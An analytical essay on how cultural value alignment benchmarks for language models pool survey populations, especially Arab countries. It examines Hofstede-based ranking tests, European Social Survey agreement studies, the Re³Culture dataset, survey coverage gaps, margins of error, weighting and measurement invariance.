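Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) followed this last warning in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*. Their Cultural Alignment Test uses only the order in which the United States, China and "Arab countries" rank, not their exact scores.

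1. The researchers put the 24 questions of Hofstede's 2013 questionnaire to a model, five times each, and average the answers.
2. They do this once per group. In one version, an English persona prompt names the country or region. In the other there is no persona, and the language of the questions (English, Chinese or Arabic) represents the group.
3. Hofstede's formulas turn the averages into six dimension scores per group. The unknown constant C doesn't matter, because it is the same for all three groups and can't change their order.
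4. For each dimension, the researchers compare the model's order with the order of Hofstede's published scores.

The comparison uses Kendall's tau, which looks at the groups two at a time. Three groups make three pairs. If c pairs are in the right order, d are in the wrong order and there are no ties, then

tau = (c − d) ÷ (c + d)

On masculinity, for example, Hofstede ranks China first, the United States second and Arab countries third. A model that swaps China and the United States gets two pairs right and one wrong, so its tau is 0.33. Without ties, tau can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1. When two groups tie, a correction changes the denominator, and a few more values become possible, such as 0.82 and 0.

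This measure is very coarse because three groups can be ordered in only six ways, so a random guess scores a perfect 1 one time in six. Averaging over six dimensions helps, but the average for random orders would still typically be about 0.26 away from zero. With personas, the average tau was 0.11 for GPT-4, −0.39 for GPT-3.5 and −0.73 for Llama 2. Guessing could easily produce GPT-4's result, but Llama 2's is low enough to suggest that it tended to reverse the order.

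Masoud and colleagues also counted how often each group was ranked in the wrong place. Averaged over the three models, Arab countries were misplaced on 82% of dimensions, the United States on 81% and China on 67%. Random ordering would misplace each group 67% of the time. The Arab and American groups were each misplaced in 14 of 17 results (Llama 2 had no usable result for long-term orientation), so the one-point difference comes only from averaging the models' percentages. The test gives no reason to think that these models misjudged Arabs more than Americans. All three models are also long out of date.

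The reported results also don't match the answers in the paper's appendix. For the GPT-4 personas, the listed answers give individualism scores, before adding C, of 91 for the American, 0 for the Arab and −28 for the Chinese. The masculinity scores are 0 for the Chinese, −7 for the American and −35 for the Arab. Both rankings match Hofstede's, so tau should be 1 on both dimensions, but the paper reports 0.33 on both and says GPT-4 misplaced Arab countries on every dimension. For GPT-3.5, identical answers appear under two different settings, but the average taus are −0.39 and 0.39. Perhaps some tables come from the wrong run. Until someone repeats the test, the 82% isn't reliable even as a historical figure.

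### What splitting the Arab group would change

Masoud and colleagues knew of the newer country scores. They cite the 2021 study and mention that it led to an update of Hofstede's data, but their test still treats the Arab countries as one group.

The table below shows how much it would matter to replace that group with a single country. It uses the Arab scores above, the United States scores from *Appendix 5 Hofstede Dimensions*, and the China scores from the University of Tartu's *Kultuuriindeksid Hofstede (2017) järgi*.

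| | United States | China | Pooled Arab score | Seven Arab countries | Effect of splitting on the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 40 | 80 | 80 | 62 to 103 | Iraq and Libya are above China, Egypt ties with it, the other four are below |
| Individualism | 91 | 20 | 38 | 31 to 48 | None |
| Masculinity | 62 | 66 | 52 | 43 to 66 | Libya rises from last place to a tie with China |
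| Uncertainty avoidance | 46 | 30 | 68 | 55 to 96 | None |

Splitting the Arab group by country makes no difference on two of the four dimensions, because the United States and China are so far from all seven Arab countries. On power distance, the right answer depends on the country. A model that gives its Arab persona a higher score than its Chinese one would be right about Iraq and wrong about Lebanon. Hofstede's pooled score for the Arab region is tied with China's, so it can't be used to rank the two, but Masoud and colleagues rank them separately on this dimension anyway.

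These comparisons assume that Arab students' scores, once anchored, are comparable to those of American and Chinese IBM employees. Hofstede's point about apples and oranges gives good reason to doubt that, so the table is more useful for showing how sensitive the test is than for correcting its results.

A benchmark that measures distance instead of order would be more sensitive to splitting the pooled group into countries. If a model has a power distance of 80 on a scale of 0 to 100, the common scoring formula gives it a perfect 1.0 against the pooled score, but 0.82 against Lebanon and 0.77 against Libya.

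Another option is to rank all seven Arab countries together with the United States and China. Nine groups make 36 pairs, so tau could take many more values, and getting a perfect score by luck would be practically impossible. But 21 of those pairs would compare one Arab country with another, so the test would depend mostly on differences that the two student surveys disagree about. It would first need better national samples, which some newer Arabic benchmarks use.

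### Other pooled regions

GLOBE, which surveyed managers and grouped their societies into ten clusters, defines the region differently from Hofstede. Its Middle East cluster consists of Egypt, Kuwait, Morocco, Qatar and Turkey, according to GLOBE's *Middle East* page. Only Egypt and Kuwait are also in Hofstede's Arab group, and Turkey isn't an Arab country. A model's closeness to "the Middle East" in GLOBE's data and its closeness to "Arab countries" in Hofstede's are therefore measured against different populations, and the two surveys also differ in their questions and respondents.

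GLOBE describes the cluster as high on power distance and particularly low on gender egalitarianism. Qatar's scores in *Appendix 6 Descriptive Statistics GLOBE Cultural Practices* fit this description poorly. Qatar scores 4.73 on power distance, below the United States at 4.88, while Morocco scores 5.80. On gender egalitarianism, Qatar scores 3.63, above the English-speaking cluster's average of 3.40, while Kuwait scores 2.58. A developer who relied on the cluster's description would expect Qatar to score above the United States on power distance and below it on gender egalitarianism.

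Researchers who use the World Values Survey often group countries by the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places societies on two dimensions and divides them into cultural zones. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took one country from each of eight zones and trained a separate model on each country's survey answers. The models then negotiated with one another over contentious topics. Iraq was the only Arab country among the eight. A published example of a negotiation labels the two sides "English-Speaking culture" and "African-Islamic culture".

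This is substitution rather than pooling, because one country's answers represent the whole zone. Its advantage over a regional mean is that the training data kept the share of Iraqis who chose each option, and so preserved their disagreements. But the data included no answers from Moroccans or Egyptians, or from the many African and Muslim societies that the label suggests. Iraq is also a questionable representative of even its Arab neighbors. In Almutairi and colleagues' student survey, it scored 96 on uncertainty avoidance, and none of the other six countries scored above 70.

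## How much do people differ within a country or culture?

Survey researchers disagree about whether nations are useful units for comparing values. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) examined how much people's priorities differ between countries and how far people in the same country share them. They used one values questionnaire completed by 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, another completed by representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and World Values Survey answers from 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and concluded that the data refute "strong claims that culture determines values".

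Values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence were highly important everywhere, and people largely agreed on them, so these values do little to distinguish one country from another. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for a shared national culture. Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out the possibility that the result was an artifact of people rating themselves against their compatriots, or of people in some countries using answer scales differently.

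Ten years later, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defended the nation as a unit of analysis in *On “Nationology”*. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so differences between individuals are not a valid objection. They averaged World Values Survey answers within towns and sub-national regions, and found that nations accounted for most of the variation among these averages. Averaging, they say, cancels out individual quirks and leaves what the people of a place have in common, an effect they call the "miracle of aggregation". Grouping people by ethnicity, language, religion or social position added almost nothing to what nationality explained.

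### How both can be right

In the Arab Opinion Index, 86% of respondents in the Gulf said their country was headed in the right direction, compared with 39% in the Mashreq. That gap is very large for an opinion survey, yet region accounts for 12% of the variance in individual answers, and the other 88% is disagreement among people in the same region. This calculation counts a yes as 1 and any other answer as 0, and gives the index's four regions equal weight. The variance between the regional means is 0.029, out of a total variance of 0.242.

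Suppose a researcher compares the average answers of groups of 100 people, each group drawn at random from a single region. The variance within regions falls by a factor of 100, from 0.212 to 0.002, while the variance between regions stays at 0.029. Region now accounts for 93% of the variance, up from 12% among individuals, even though the individual answers are the same. The 12% figure is relevant for guessing what one person from the Mashreq thinks, and the 93% figure for telling regions apart by their averages.

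Averaging over enough people produces this jump for any grouping whose means differ at all. The finding about towns is therefore weaker evidence for the influence of nations than it first appears. It is still informative because real towns are not random samples. They differ in wealth, religion and ethnic makeup, yet their averages cluster by nation.

Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, think researchers have failed to appreciate how much two traditions differ. Cross-cultural psychology studies how culture shapes individual minds, while the tradition Hofstede pioneered studies differences between societies. Akaliyski and Welzel are among the co-authors, so some of those who insist on separating the two traditions are defenders of national culture. In value alignment benchmarks, individual agreement belongs to the first tradition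 and the pooled-mean score to the second.

### Ten models and 50,116 respondents

Wightman and colleagues examined this dispute in language models in August 2026. They took 47 questions on values and opinions from the European Social Survey's eleventh wave. Three of these, about climate change, each came in three versions with different answer scales, making 53 items. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek each item 20 times in English, and used each model's most common answer. Their main results use the 45 items that every model answered at least once. For each model, they measured how far each group's average individual agreement was from the overall average, then averaged this deviation across the ten models.

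The last column below shows the gaps as steps on a five-option item, where each step lowers the score by 0.2 under the study's version of the scoring formula.

| Groups compared | Gap in individual agreement | Steps on a five-option item |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 | 0.45 |
| Protestants on one side, Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians on the other | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| People who feel most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.0385 | 0.19 |
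| Women and men | 0.0095 | 0.05 |

Sweden had the highest score of the 30 countries and Bulgaria the lowest, and the gap between them is larger than the gap between groups on any single social trait. On a five-option item, the models' answers were on average almost half a step further from Bulgarians' answers than from Swedes'. Most pairs of countries have much closer scores. The standard deviation of the country averages was between 0.017 and 0.032, depending on the model. If the averages follow a bell curve, two countries picked at random would typically differ by 0.02 to 0.04, which is no more than the gap between people at the two ends of the household income question.

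Agreement also rose with education, with a noticeable jump between master's and doctorate holders. It was lower for religious people, the unemployed, and people who don't feel part of their country's ethnic majority. Wightman and colleagues suspect that questions on gender equality and gay rights explain some of this, because most models either refuse them or answer in favor of equal rights, and many traditional respondents disagree.

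Averaging over the models can mislead in the same way as averaging over people. Whether a young or an old person is served worse depends mainly on which model they use. The models agreed least with the youngest and oldest generations on average, but this pattern came from combining models that differed from one another.

The absolute scores are also less certain than they look. The researchers resampled each model's 20 answers to see how much chance affected the results. DeepSeek V4's average agreement could fall between about 0.59 and 0.65, because its answers varied a lot between attempts. The differences between groups of people, which are what matter here, stayed stable.

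The study measures how unequally the models fit different people, which is the right quantity for judging a benchmark but can understate how much the people themselves differ. If a model answers 3 on a five-point item, a country where everyone answers 1 and a country where everyone answers 5 have the same agreement with it, even though their answers are as far apart as the scale allows.

### Is it only the mix of people?

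Swedes might agree with the models more than Bulgarians do only because Sweden has more graduates and fewer Orthodox Christians. If so, a benchmark could group people by social traits instead of by country. Wightman and colleagues tested this explanation with inverse propensity weighting, which adjusts each country's sample to have roughly the same social makeup as the full European sample.

Suppose 30% of all respondents have a degree, but only 10% of those in one country do. Each graduate in that country then counts as three people and each non-graduate as 0.78, so that graduates make up 30% of the country's weighted sample. The study did this for 15 traits at once, including education, income, occupation, religion, age and time spent online. It used a statistical model to estimate how likely a person with a given combination of traits was to live in their country, and gave more weight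 to people for whom this was less likely.

Adjusting for social makeup brought the country averages only slightly closer together, which suggests that social makeup explains little of the difference between countries. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. The largest drop was 15%, for Mistral Large, and the smallest was 1%, for DeepSeek V4. For six of the ten models, the change was within the margin of error.

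The method works only if every country has enough people of every kind. But the statistical model picked the right country out of 30 for 35% of respondents from the 15 traits alone, which means that some combinations of traits are common in one country and nearly absent in another. Where a combination is rare, the few people who have it would represent everyone like them. To limit this, the researchers capped the weights of the most unusual 4.6% of respondents. Leaving such people out instead changed the result for some countries, notably Israel, but preserved the overall spread and the broad order.

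Religious denomination remained noticeably unbalanced after the adjustment. It is also the trait with the largest gap in agreement, so some of the apparent difference between countries may still be a difference between Protestants and Orthodox Christians. But the adjustment brought the countries closer together on every trait, so if the mix of people were the main cause of the differences in agreement, those differences should have shrunk by more than a few percent.

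### How much a person's country explains

Wightman and colleagues next tried to predict each respondent's agreement score from their country, their 15 social traits, or both. They fitted the predictions on nine tenths of the respondents and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this until each tenth had been tested, so the results show how well the predictions work for people whose data was not used to fit them.

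Country alone explained 7.3% of the variance in agreement for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. The researchers report that for every model, this was at least on par with what all 15 traits explained together. Country and traits combined explained between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the variance. This was much more than either explained alone, so a person's country and social position carry largely different information.

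Country and personal traits together explain less than half of the variance in people's agreement with a model. Knowing someone's country reduces the typical error in guessing their agreement by 4% to 15%, and knowing both reduces it by 15% to 24%. Some of the remaining variance is noise from careless answers, and some is real disagreement between people who match on all 16 characteristics.

For nine of the models, the predictions improved little when they treated combinations of characteristics separately, such as older Catholics in Poland. The researchers infer that the social divides are largely the same across Europe. The traits add a lot to the predictions, which seems to contradict Akaliyski and colleagues' finding that other groupings add almost nothing beyond nationality. One likely reason for the difference is that the World Values Survey covers the whole world, where nations differ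 more than they do within Europe. Another is that the European study predicts individuals' agreement with a model, whereas the case for grouping people by nation rests largely on averages.

Mistral Large was the exception. Country alone explained only 7.3%, while country and traits together explained at least 27.8%, and combinations made a noticeable difference. This may be partly because the model tends to choose middle answers. A model that always answers 3 out of 5 scores 0.8 with someone who answers only 2s and 4s, and 0.6 with someone who answers only 1s and 5s, whichever side they take. Such a model's agreement scores therefore reflect how strongly people express themselves rather than what they believe. One of the Claude models has the same tendency, but the study's main text names Opus 4.7 and its appendix points to Opus 4.6. Since these two models produced the highest figures, 42.8%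 and 27.8%, at least one of the upper limits may partly reflect answering style. The researchers checked what a model that always chose the midpoint would score with each group, and found that midpoint answers couldn't account for the main patterns.

### Abstract values and concrete issues

How much country matters also depends on the questions asked. Twenty-one of the European Social Survey's items are short portraits from a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who also wrote the 2011 paper with Fischer. Respondents indicate how much they resemble the person in each portrait, such as one who thinks it is important to be rich or one who believes people should follow rules at all times. The other items ask about concrete matters, such as whether gay couples should be allowed to adopt, whether European unification should go further, and how much people trust the United Nations.

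When Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 21 portraits, country alone explained a much smaller share for the OpenAI and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium, both in absolute terms and relative to the social traits. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country still explained far more than the traits. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to questions about current issues reflect a country's political climate and media, which its residents share regardless of income or faith.

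Fischer and Schwartz studied abstract value priorities and found little difference between countries. Two people in different countries may agree that everyone should have equal opportunities and still disagree about whether to fine businesses that pay women less than men. There is therefore less reason to divide people by country in a benchmark built from abstract items than in one built from policy questions. But abstract items can make a model look aligned with people who would object to its position on almost any practical matter.

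### Re³Culture and its stand-ins

In October 2026, Yao, Hwang and colleagues introduced Re³Culture, a dataset on the values of people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* They report more than 700 participants in the abstract and 924 in the table of dataset sizes: 210 Chinese, 186 Japanese, 186 South Koreans and 342 Singaporeans. To qualify, participants needed a sustained connection with the culture, judged by nationality, residence, language, family background and the culture they identify with. The researchers then sought a spread of ages, genders and regions, or of ethnic groups in Singapore. They don't claim that the samples match the national populations.

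Participants completed the 21-item Schwartz questionnaire and Hofstede's questionnaire. They also wrote answers to situations they considered important in their culture, such as whether to accept a classmate's exam notes without being sure of returning the favor. The researchers combined each person's Schwartz answers into scores on ten values, such as security and tradition, then subtracted the person's average over the ten, so the scores show how important each value is to that person relative to the others. The distance between two groups is the difference between their mean scores, averaged over the ten values. A distance of 0.3 means the groups differ on average by about a third of a step on a six-point answer scale.

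Yao and colleagues then asked what could replace a culture's full sample. Random subsets with between 20% and 80% of its participants came closest. Demographic subgroups, such as only the women or only one age bracket, and the full samples of other cultures were further away. A small random sample of Koreans therefore describes Koreans better than a large sample of Japanese people or a sample from one part of Korean society does. The comparison somewhat favors the random subsets, because a subset with 80% of the participants contains most of the people in the full sample, whereas another culture's sample contains none of them.

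The paper also reports that differences between demographic groups within a culture "approach or exceed those between cultures", with distances of 0.306 and 0.354. If the numbers follow the order of that sentence, 0.306 is the distance between subgroups of the same culture and 0.354 is the distance between cultures. The distance between subgroups is then 86% of the distance between cultures, so these two numbers support "approach" but not "exceed".

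Even 86% is probably too high, because small groups differ by chance. The recruitment form has six adult age brackets, and if the Japanese sample were split equally among them, each would have 31 people. If people's scores on a value have a standard deviation of one step, two random groups of 31 from the same population would have a distance of about 0.20, and two samples of 186 would have a distance of about 0.08. The distance formula doesn't correct for group size. A rough correction under these assumptions reduces the distances to 0.23 between subgroups and 0.34 between cultures, so the subgroup distance is about two thirds of the cultural one.

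Two thirds is still a lot, but the figure depends on which cultures the dataset contains. China, Japan and South Korea share Confucian influences. Comparing Japan with Brazil or Nigeria might have produced a much larger distance between cultures, while the distances within Japan would have stayed the same.

The written answers also show variation within a single person. Yao and colleagues tested whether a participant's questionnaire profile predicts which of two values they rank higher in a concrete situation. It did so about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the four cultures, participants put conformity above self-direction in situations about law and rights, but self-direction far above conformity in situations about personal life choices. The method adds some noise, because a language model sorted the participants' chosen values into Schwartz's ten categories. But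 with a result so close to chance, a questionnaire average is a poor guide to what even the people who answered it would want in a particular case.

### Personal values and perceived norms

Participants completed each task twice, once for their own values and once for what they believed their community expects. The two sets of answers were similar but not identical. Yao and colleagues point out that perceptions of a community can overemphasize its most visible norms, reflect stereotypes and lag behind changes in private opinion.

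Benchmarks differ in whether they compare models with people's own views or with perceived norms. Respondents to the World Values Survey mostly give their own views. ArabPref's annotators judged whether a behavior was right for their country, which is closer to a perceived norm. A persona prompt arguably elicits a perceived norm too, so a benchmark that compares the reply with survey answers would mix norms with personal views.

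The size of the gap between personal and community answers in Re³Culture's written responses is unreliable. The quality reviewers failed any annotator whose personal and community answers were highly similar in more than 80% of cases, and flagged those above 60%. This rule was presumably meant to catch copying and pasting, but it also penalizes people who honestly share their community's values. The reviewers could also fail a statement of community norms for representing "only a very small minority viewpoint", which makes the community answers look more uniform. Neither rule applied to the questionnaires, so the difference found there is more trustworthy.

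### Simulated respondents

Some researchers have language models play members of a culture to save the cost of interviews. Yao and colleagues tested how well this works with general models such as GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, models developed in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and versions of Alibaba's Qwen trained on data about a specific country. They asked the models for their default judgments, the values widely shared in a culture, or the personal views of one respondent with a given demographic profile.

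When the models weren't role-playing, their answers were far from those of all four communities. Role-playing brought their answers closer on the questionnaires, but they were still further from the full sample than random subsets of real participants were. Role-playing didn't consistently help on the written situations.

A model's answers also varied less across demographic profiles than real people's answers varied across demographic groups. This may be partly because the researchers collected only one answer per profile and used a temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and 0.2 gives more uniform answers than the usual 1.0. A higher temperature would have spread the answers out, but random variation wouldn't reproduce the specific differences between older and younger Japanese people.

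The models also fit some people within a culture better than others. Their answers were closer to those of adults aged 18 to 44 than to those of people aged 45 and over. In Singapore, they were closer to the answers of Chinese, Indian and Malay participants than to those of smaller groups such as Eurasians. Small samples could explain part of the Singaporean result, because the average of a few people's answers lies further from almost any reference point by chance alone. For nearly all the cultures, the simulations were also closer to the perceived norms than to participants' personal values. Yao and colleagues infer that models mainly reproduce widely visible narratives about a culture. Benchmark makers who used such simulations to fill gaps in a survey would underestimate disagreement within the target group, probably most of all for the people who have been written about least.

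### Countries as a unit

The evidence for keeping countries separate is fairly strong. In Europe, a person's country explains about as much of the variation in their agreement with a model as 15 other characteristics combined, and adjusting for those 15 barely reduces the differences between countries. In East and Southeast Asia, a sample from one culture is a poor substitute for a sample from another, even when the two share much of their history. Merging several countries into one target group therefore discards information that religion, income and education cannot replace.

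The case for dividing people only by country is much weaker. Country leaves at least 72% of the variance in individual agreement unexplained, and social traits explain a good part of that. Because these traits relate to agreement in much the same way across Europe, a benchmark there could report each country's average along with Europe-wide gaps by religion, education and income. It would not need a separate figure for every combination of country and traits, most of which would have only a handful of respondents.

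It is unknown how far this applies to Arab countries, since neither study includes one. In the European study, Muslims had the lowest agreement of any social group, 0.035 below average, but most of the countries surveyed have Christian majorities. That figure isn't enough to tell whether a model fits devout and secular Egyptians equally well, or how either group compares with Tunisians. Answering those questions would require survey samples large enough to divide each Arab country into such groups.

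## What can the survey samples stand for?

Distinguishing between Arab countries, and even more so between groups within them, depends on surveys that covered only some of those countries. For MENAValues, Zahraei and Asgari used nine countries from the World Values Survey's seventh wave, only seven of which are Arab. Arab Center Washington DC's *Arab Opinion Index 2022* (2023) reports 33,300 interviews in 14 Arab countries, and the center's *Arab Opinion Index 2025* (2026) reports that the next round added Syria. Arab Barometer, another large survey project in the region, covers fewer countries.

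| Survey | Fieldwork | Arab countries |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, Wave 7 | 2017–2022 | Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco, Tunisia |
| Arab Opinion Index 2022 | June–December 2022 | The seven above, plus Algeria, Kuwait, Mauritania, Palestine, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Sudan |
| Arab Opinion Index 2024–25 | November 2024–August 2025 | The same 14, plus Syria |
| Arab Barometer, Wave VIII | From September 2023 | Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Mauritania, Morocco, Palestine, Tunisia |
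| Arab Barometer, Wave IX | August 2025–May 2026 | Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Mauritania, Morocco, Palestine, Syria, Tunisia |

Seven of the Arab League's 22 members appear in none of these rounds: Bahrain, the Comoros, Djibouti, Oman, Somalia, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. Arab Barometer's *Data Downloads* page lists Yemen in the 2018–2019 wave and Saudi Arabia in 2010–2011. Arab Barometer attributes the gaps to lack of funding, instability and government restrictions, so the surveys probably under-represent people living under the most restrictive governments.

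Coverage also differs by topic. In MENAValues, answers from Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia come only from the Arab Opinion Index, and 82% of the index's 573 questions are about governance. About 29 of them concern social and cultural identity, compared with about 139 of the questions from the World Values Survey. Zahraei and Asgari asked the models every question for all 16 countries, so a model may answer a World Values Survey question as an average Saudi even though there are no Saudi answers to compare its answer with.

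### Citizens, residents and skipped questions

Foreigners make up most of the population of Kuwait and Qatar, but Gulf samples probably leave out migrant workers. *What Do Arabs Think About When They Think About Migration?*, which comes from the index's publisher, describes the respondents as a "representative sample of 180,911 Arab citizens". Arab Barometer's questionnaire for Wave VIII, which included Kuwait, likewise introduces a survey of "the opinions of citizens". Both phrases suggest that only citizens were interviewed, although neither is a formal rule about who is eligible. If so, a Qatari reference point describes a small minority of the people who live in Qatar, and it suits a target group called "Qataris" but not one called "people in Qatar".

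Interviewers don't ask every question in every country. In the 2024–25 round, they didn't ask people in Palestine, Lebanon and Syria whether the state applies the law equally. The published results for a similar question, whether the state represents all citizens equally, also cover only the other 12 countries. On average, 39% in those countries said it does, but only 17% of Jordanians and 13% of Iraqis did. If Palestinians, Lebanese and Syrians had answered like Jordanians and Iraqis, the average for all 15 countries would have been about 35%.

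In other cases, leaving countries out barely changes the average. The 2024–25 chart on recognizing Israel omits Iraq and Tunisia, so its average of 87% opposed covers the other 13 countries. Adding their 2022 figures would raise the average by less than one point. A benchmark maker who uses a published Arab average still has to check which countries it includes for each question.

### Margins of error

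Even where a survey covers a country, a different sample of its people would have given slightly different percentages. In a simple random sample, everyone has the same chance of selection, and picking one person doesn't make it more likely that the survey also picks their neighbour. The usual 95% margin of error for such a sample is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of respondents who give a certain answer and n is the number of respondents. In about 95 of 100 such samples, the result is within this margin of the true percentage. The margin is widest when p is 50%, as in this table.

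| Respondents | Where such a number occurs | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | A typical national sample | ±2.8 points |
| 60 | A subgroup that makes up 5% of that sample | ±12.7 points |
| 20 | The average number of IBM employees per Arab country in Hofstede's data | ±22 points |

The top row is realistic, since Arab Barometer's *Egyptian Public Opinion Factsheet 2026* (2026) is based on 1,225 people. The formula becomes unreliable for very small groups. If none of 20 respondents choose an option, it gives a margin of zero, even though an option that 10% of the population supports would go unchosen in 12% of such samples.

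A comparison of two groups is even less certain, because both figures have a margin of error. If the groups are the same size, the margin for the difference between them is about 1.4 times the margin for either group. Two subgroups of 60 people would have to differ by about 18 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

These errors carry over into benchmark scores. On the Arab Opinion Index's democracy item, the answers have a standard deviation of 0.84 steps. The mean of 60 people would have a margin of error of 0.21 steps, so a model's pooled-mean score on that item could be off by 0.07, compared with 0.016 for 1,200 people. Averaging over many questions reduces the error, but by less than it would if different people answered each question. If the same 60 people answer them all and happen to be unusually devout, they will skew the answers to every question related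 to religion.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents. The World Values Survey's new South African sample has 4,000 people, roughly triple the number in other countries. *Tracking the Pulse of the People* (Alexander, 2022) attributes the larger sample to the country's diversity. A subgroup that makes up 5% of this sample has 200 respondents and a margin of error of ±6.9 points, which is still wide.

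### Clustered samples

Sending an interviewer to a different village for every interview would be very expensive. The Arab Opinion Index and Arab Barometer therefore use clustered samples, in which they select neighbourhoods or villages and interview several people in each. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so ten interviews in one village provide less information than one interview in each of ten villages. The variance of the result grows by a factor called the design effect:

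design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of interviews per cluster, and ρ measures how alike people in the same cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than people from different clusters, and 1 if they all give the same answer. With ten interviews per cluster and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of that, about 1.2, so 1,200 respondents give ±3.4 points instead of ±2.8. A simple random sample of about 830 people would have been equally precise.

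The effect of clustering on a subgroup's margin of error depends on where its members live. If the 60 people are scattered across the country, with about one in each cluster, clustering hardly changes the margin. If they belong to a religious minority concentrated in a few villages, all 60 may come from six clusters, and with the same ρ the margin widens from ±12.7 to ±15 points.

Arab Center Washington DC gives margins of ±2 to 3 points for the countries in the 2022 index. If the interviews were split equally, each country would have about 2,380, and the formula for a simple random sample would give a margin of ±2.0 points, so the published range allows for some extra error from clustering. The same formula gives a margin of only ±0.5 points for all 33,300 interviews together, but more interviews in those 14 countries would not reduce the uncertainty about Yemen, which is not one of them.

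### What survey weights can correct

Some people are hard to reach and others refuse to take part, so a sample's makeup can differ from the population's. Post-stratification weights correct this by making each category of respondents count for its known share of the population. Suppose women are half of a country's adults but only 40% of the respondents. Each woman then counts as 1.25 respondents and each man as about 0.83. If 60% of the women and 40% of the men agree with a statement, the unweighted result is 48% and the weighted result is 50%.

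Zahraei and Asgari use the post-stratification weights that come with their two surveys. Wightman and colleagues use the European Social Survey's post-stratification weights but deliberately leave out its population weights, which would have let large countries dominate the results.

Weighting can restore a group's influence on the total, but it can't make the group's own figures more precise. If a minority is 5% of the population but only 12 of 1,200 respondents belong to it, weighting counts each of them about five times. This gives the minority its proper share of the national average, but its own average still depends on 12 people and has a margin of error of ±28 points.

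Weighting also works only for traits that appear in population statistics, such as age, sex and region. If the young men who refuse interviews are more conservative than the young men who accept, giving extra weight to those who accept doesn't correct for the missing opinions.

Weights also cannot recover opinions that respondents keep to themselves. In 2022, 57% of Saudis gave no opinion on recognizing Israel, while 38% opposed it. Leaving out people who gave no substantive answer, as Wedgwood and colleagues do, would turn that 38% into about 88%. Saudi Arabia was also one of the three countries where respondents felt least able to criticize their government, so some may have withheld their opinions out of caution. By 2024–25, the share giving no opinion had fallen to 35%, and 61% were opposed. The 88% is wrong if people who gave no opinion think differently from those who answered, and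 the survey cannot show whether they do. A benchmark can at least report how many people are missing from each reference point.

### Does a question mean the same thing everywhere?

Comparing countries requires measurement invariance, the condition that a survey item measures the same thing in each population. The Arab Opinion Index's democracy item shows how this condition might fail. When asked to define democracy, 34% of respondents mention political and civil freedoms, 20% equality and justice, 14% participation and institutions such as the transfer of power, 6% security and stability, and 5% better economic conditions. (The summaries of the 2022 and 2024–25 rounds print the same five figures, so one set may be a copy of the other.) Two people who both agree that democracy is better than other systems may therefore want different things. If the mix of definitions differs between Morocco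 and Iraq, the same average level of agreement can mean something different in each country.

Researchers usually test for invariance with several items that are meant to measure one attitude. They model each answer as

answer = τ + λ × attitude + error

where τ is the expected answer from someone whose attitude is zero, and λ is how strongly the answer responds to the attitude. The tests have three levels, each stricter than the one before:

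- Configural invariance means that the same items belong together in every country.
- Metric invariance means that λ is also the same. Researchers can then compare how the attitude relates to other things, such as age.
- Scalar invariance means that τ is the same as well. Only then can researchers safely compare averages.

Suppose people in two countries have the same average attitude, 2, and λ is 1 in both. τ is 0 in the first country but 1 in the second, perhaps because the translation makes agreement sound more polite. The average answers are 2 in the first country and 3 in the second. On a five-point item, a model that answers 2 would get a pooled-mean score of 1.0 for the first country and 0.75 for the second, although the average attitude is the same in both.

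According to Wightman and colleagues, Alemán and Woods (2016) caution that the value orientations in the World Values Survey lack the configural and metric invariance needed for meaningful comparison outside advanced post-industrial democracies, a group that includes no Arab country.

Welzel and Inglehart (2016), two researchers closely associated with the survey, replied in the same journal with *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*. They argue that researchers should judge a measure by how well it relates to things outside the questionnaire. Their example is "emancipative values", an index of support for freedom and equality. They say that the items of such an index may not correlate among individuals, yet the countries' averages can still correlate strongly with other national characteristics.

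Welzel, Brunkert, Kruse and Inglehart took this further in 2021, claiming that a failed invariance test is both inconclusive and inconsequential. Part of the dispute is about what an index is. In a reflective measure, the answers result from one underlying attitude, as fever and cough result from flu, so they should occur together. In a formative measure, the items make up the thing measured, as rent and food make up the cost of living, and they don't need to be correlated. Welzel's team treats value indexes as formative. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, object that the team gives too little theoretical reason for this and ignores the disadvantages. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree that invariance tests can mislead when the data violate the tests'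 assumptions, but point out that a measure can have all the expected correlations and still be biased.

Even if Welzel and Inglehart are right, their argument offers little support for pooling. A link between countries' averages and their political systems makes those averages useful for comparing countries, but it doesn't show that a 3 from a Moroccan means the same as a 3 from an Iraqi. Researchers have to assume this before merging the two into one reference point. The usual tests of that assumption need several items per attitude, so they don't work for most benchmarks, which score each item separately. Comparing a model with one country at a time avoids some of the difficulty, although "democracy" may still mean something different in the model's answers than in the respondents'.

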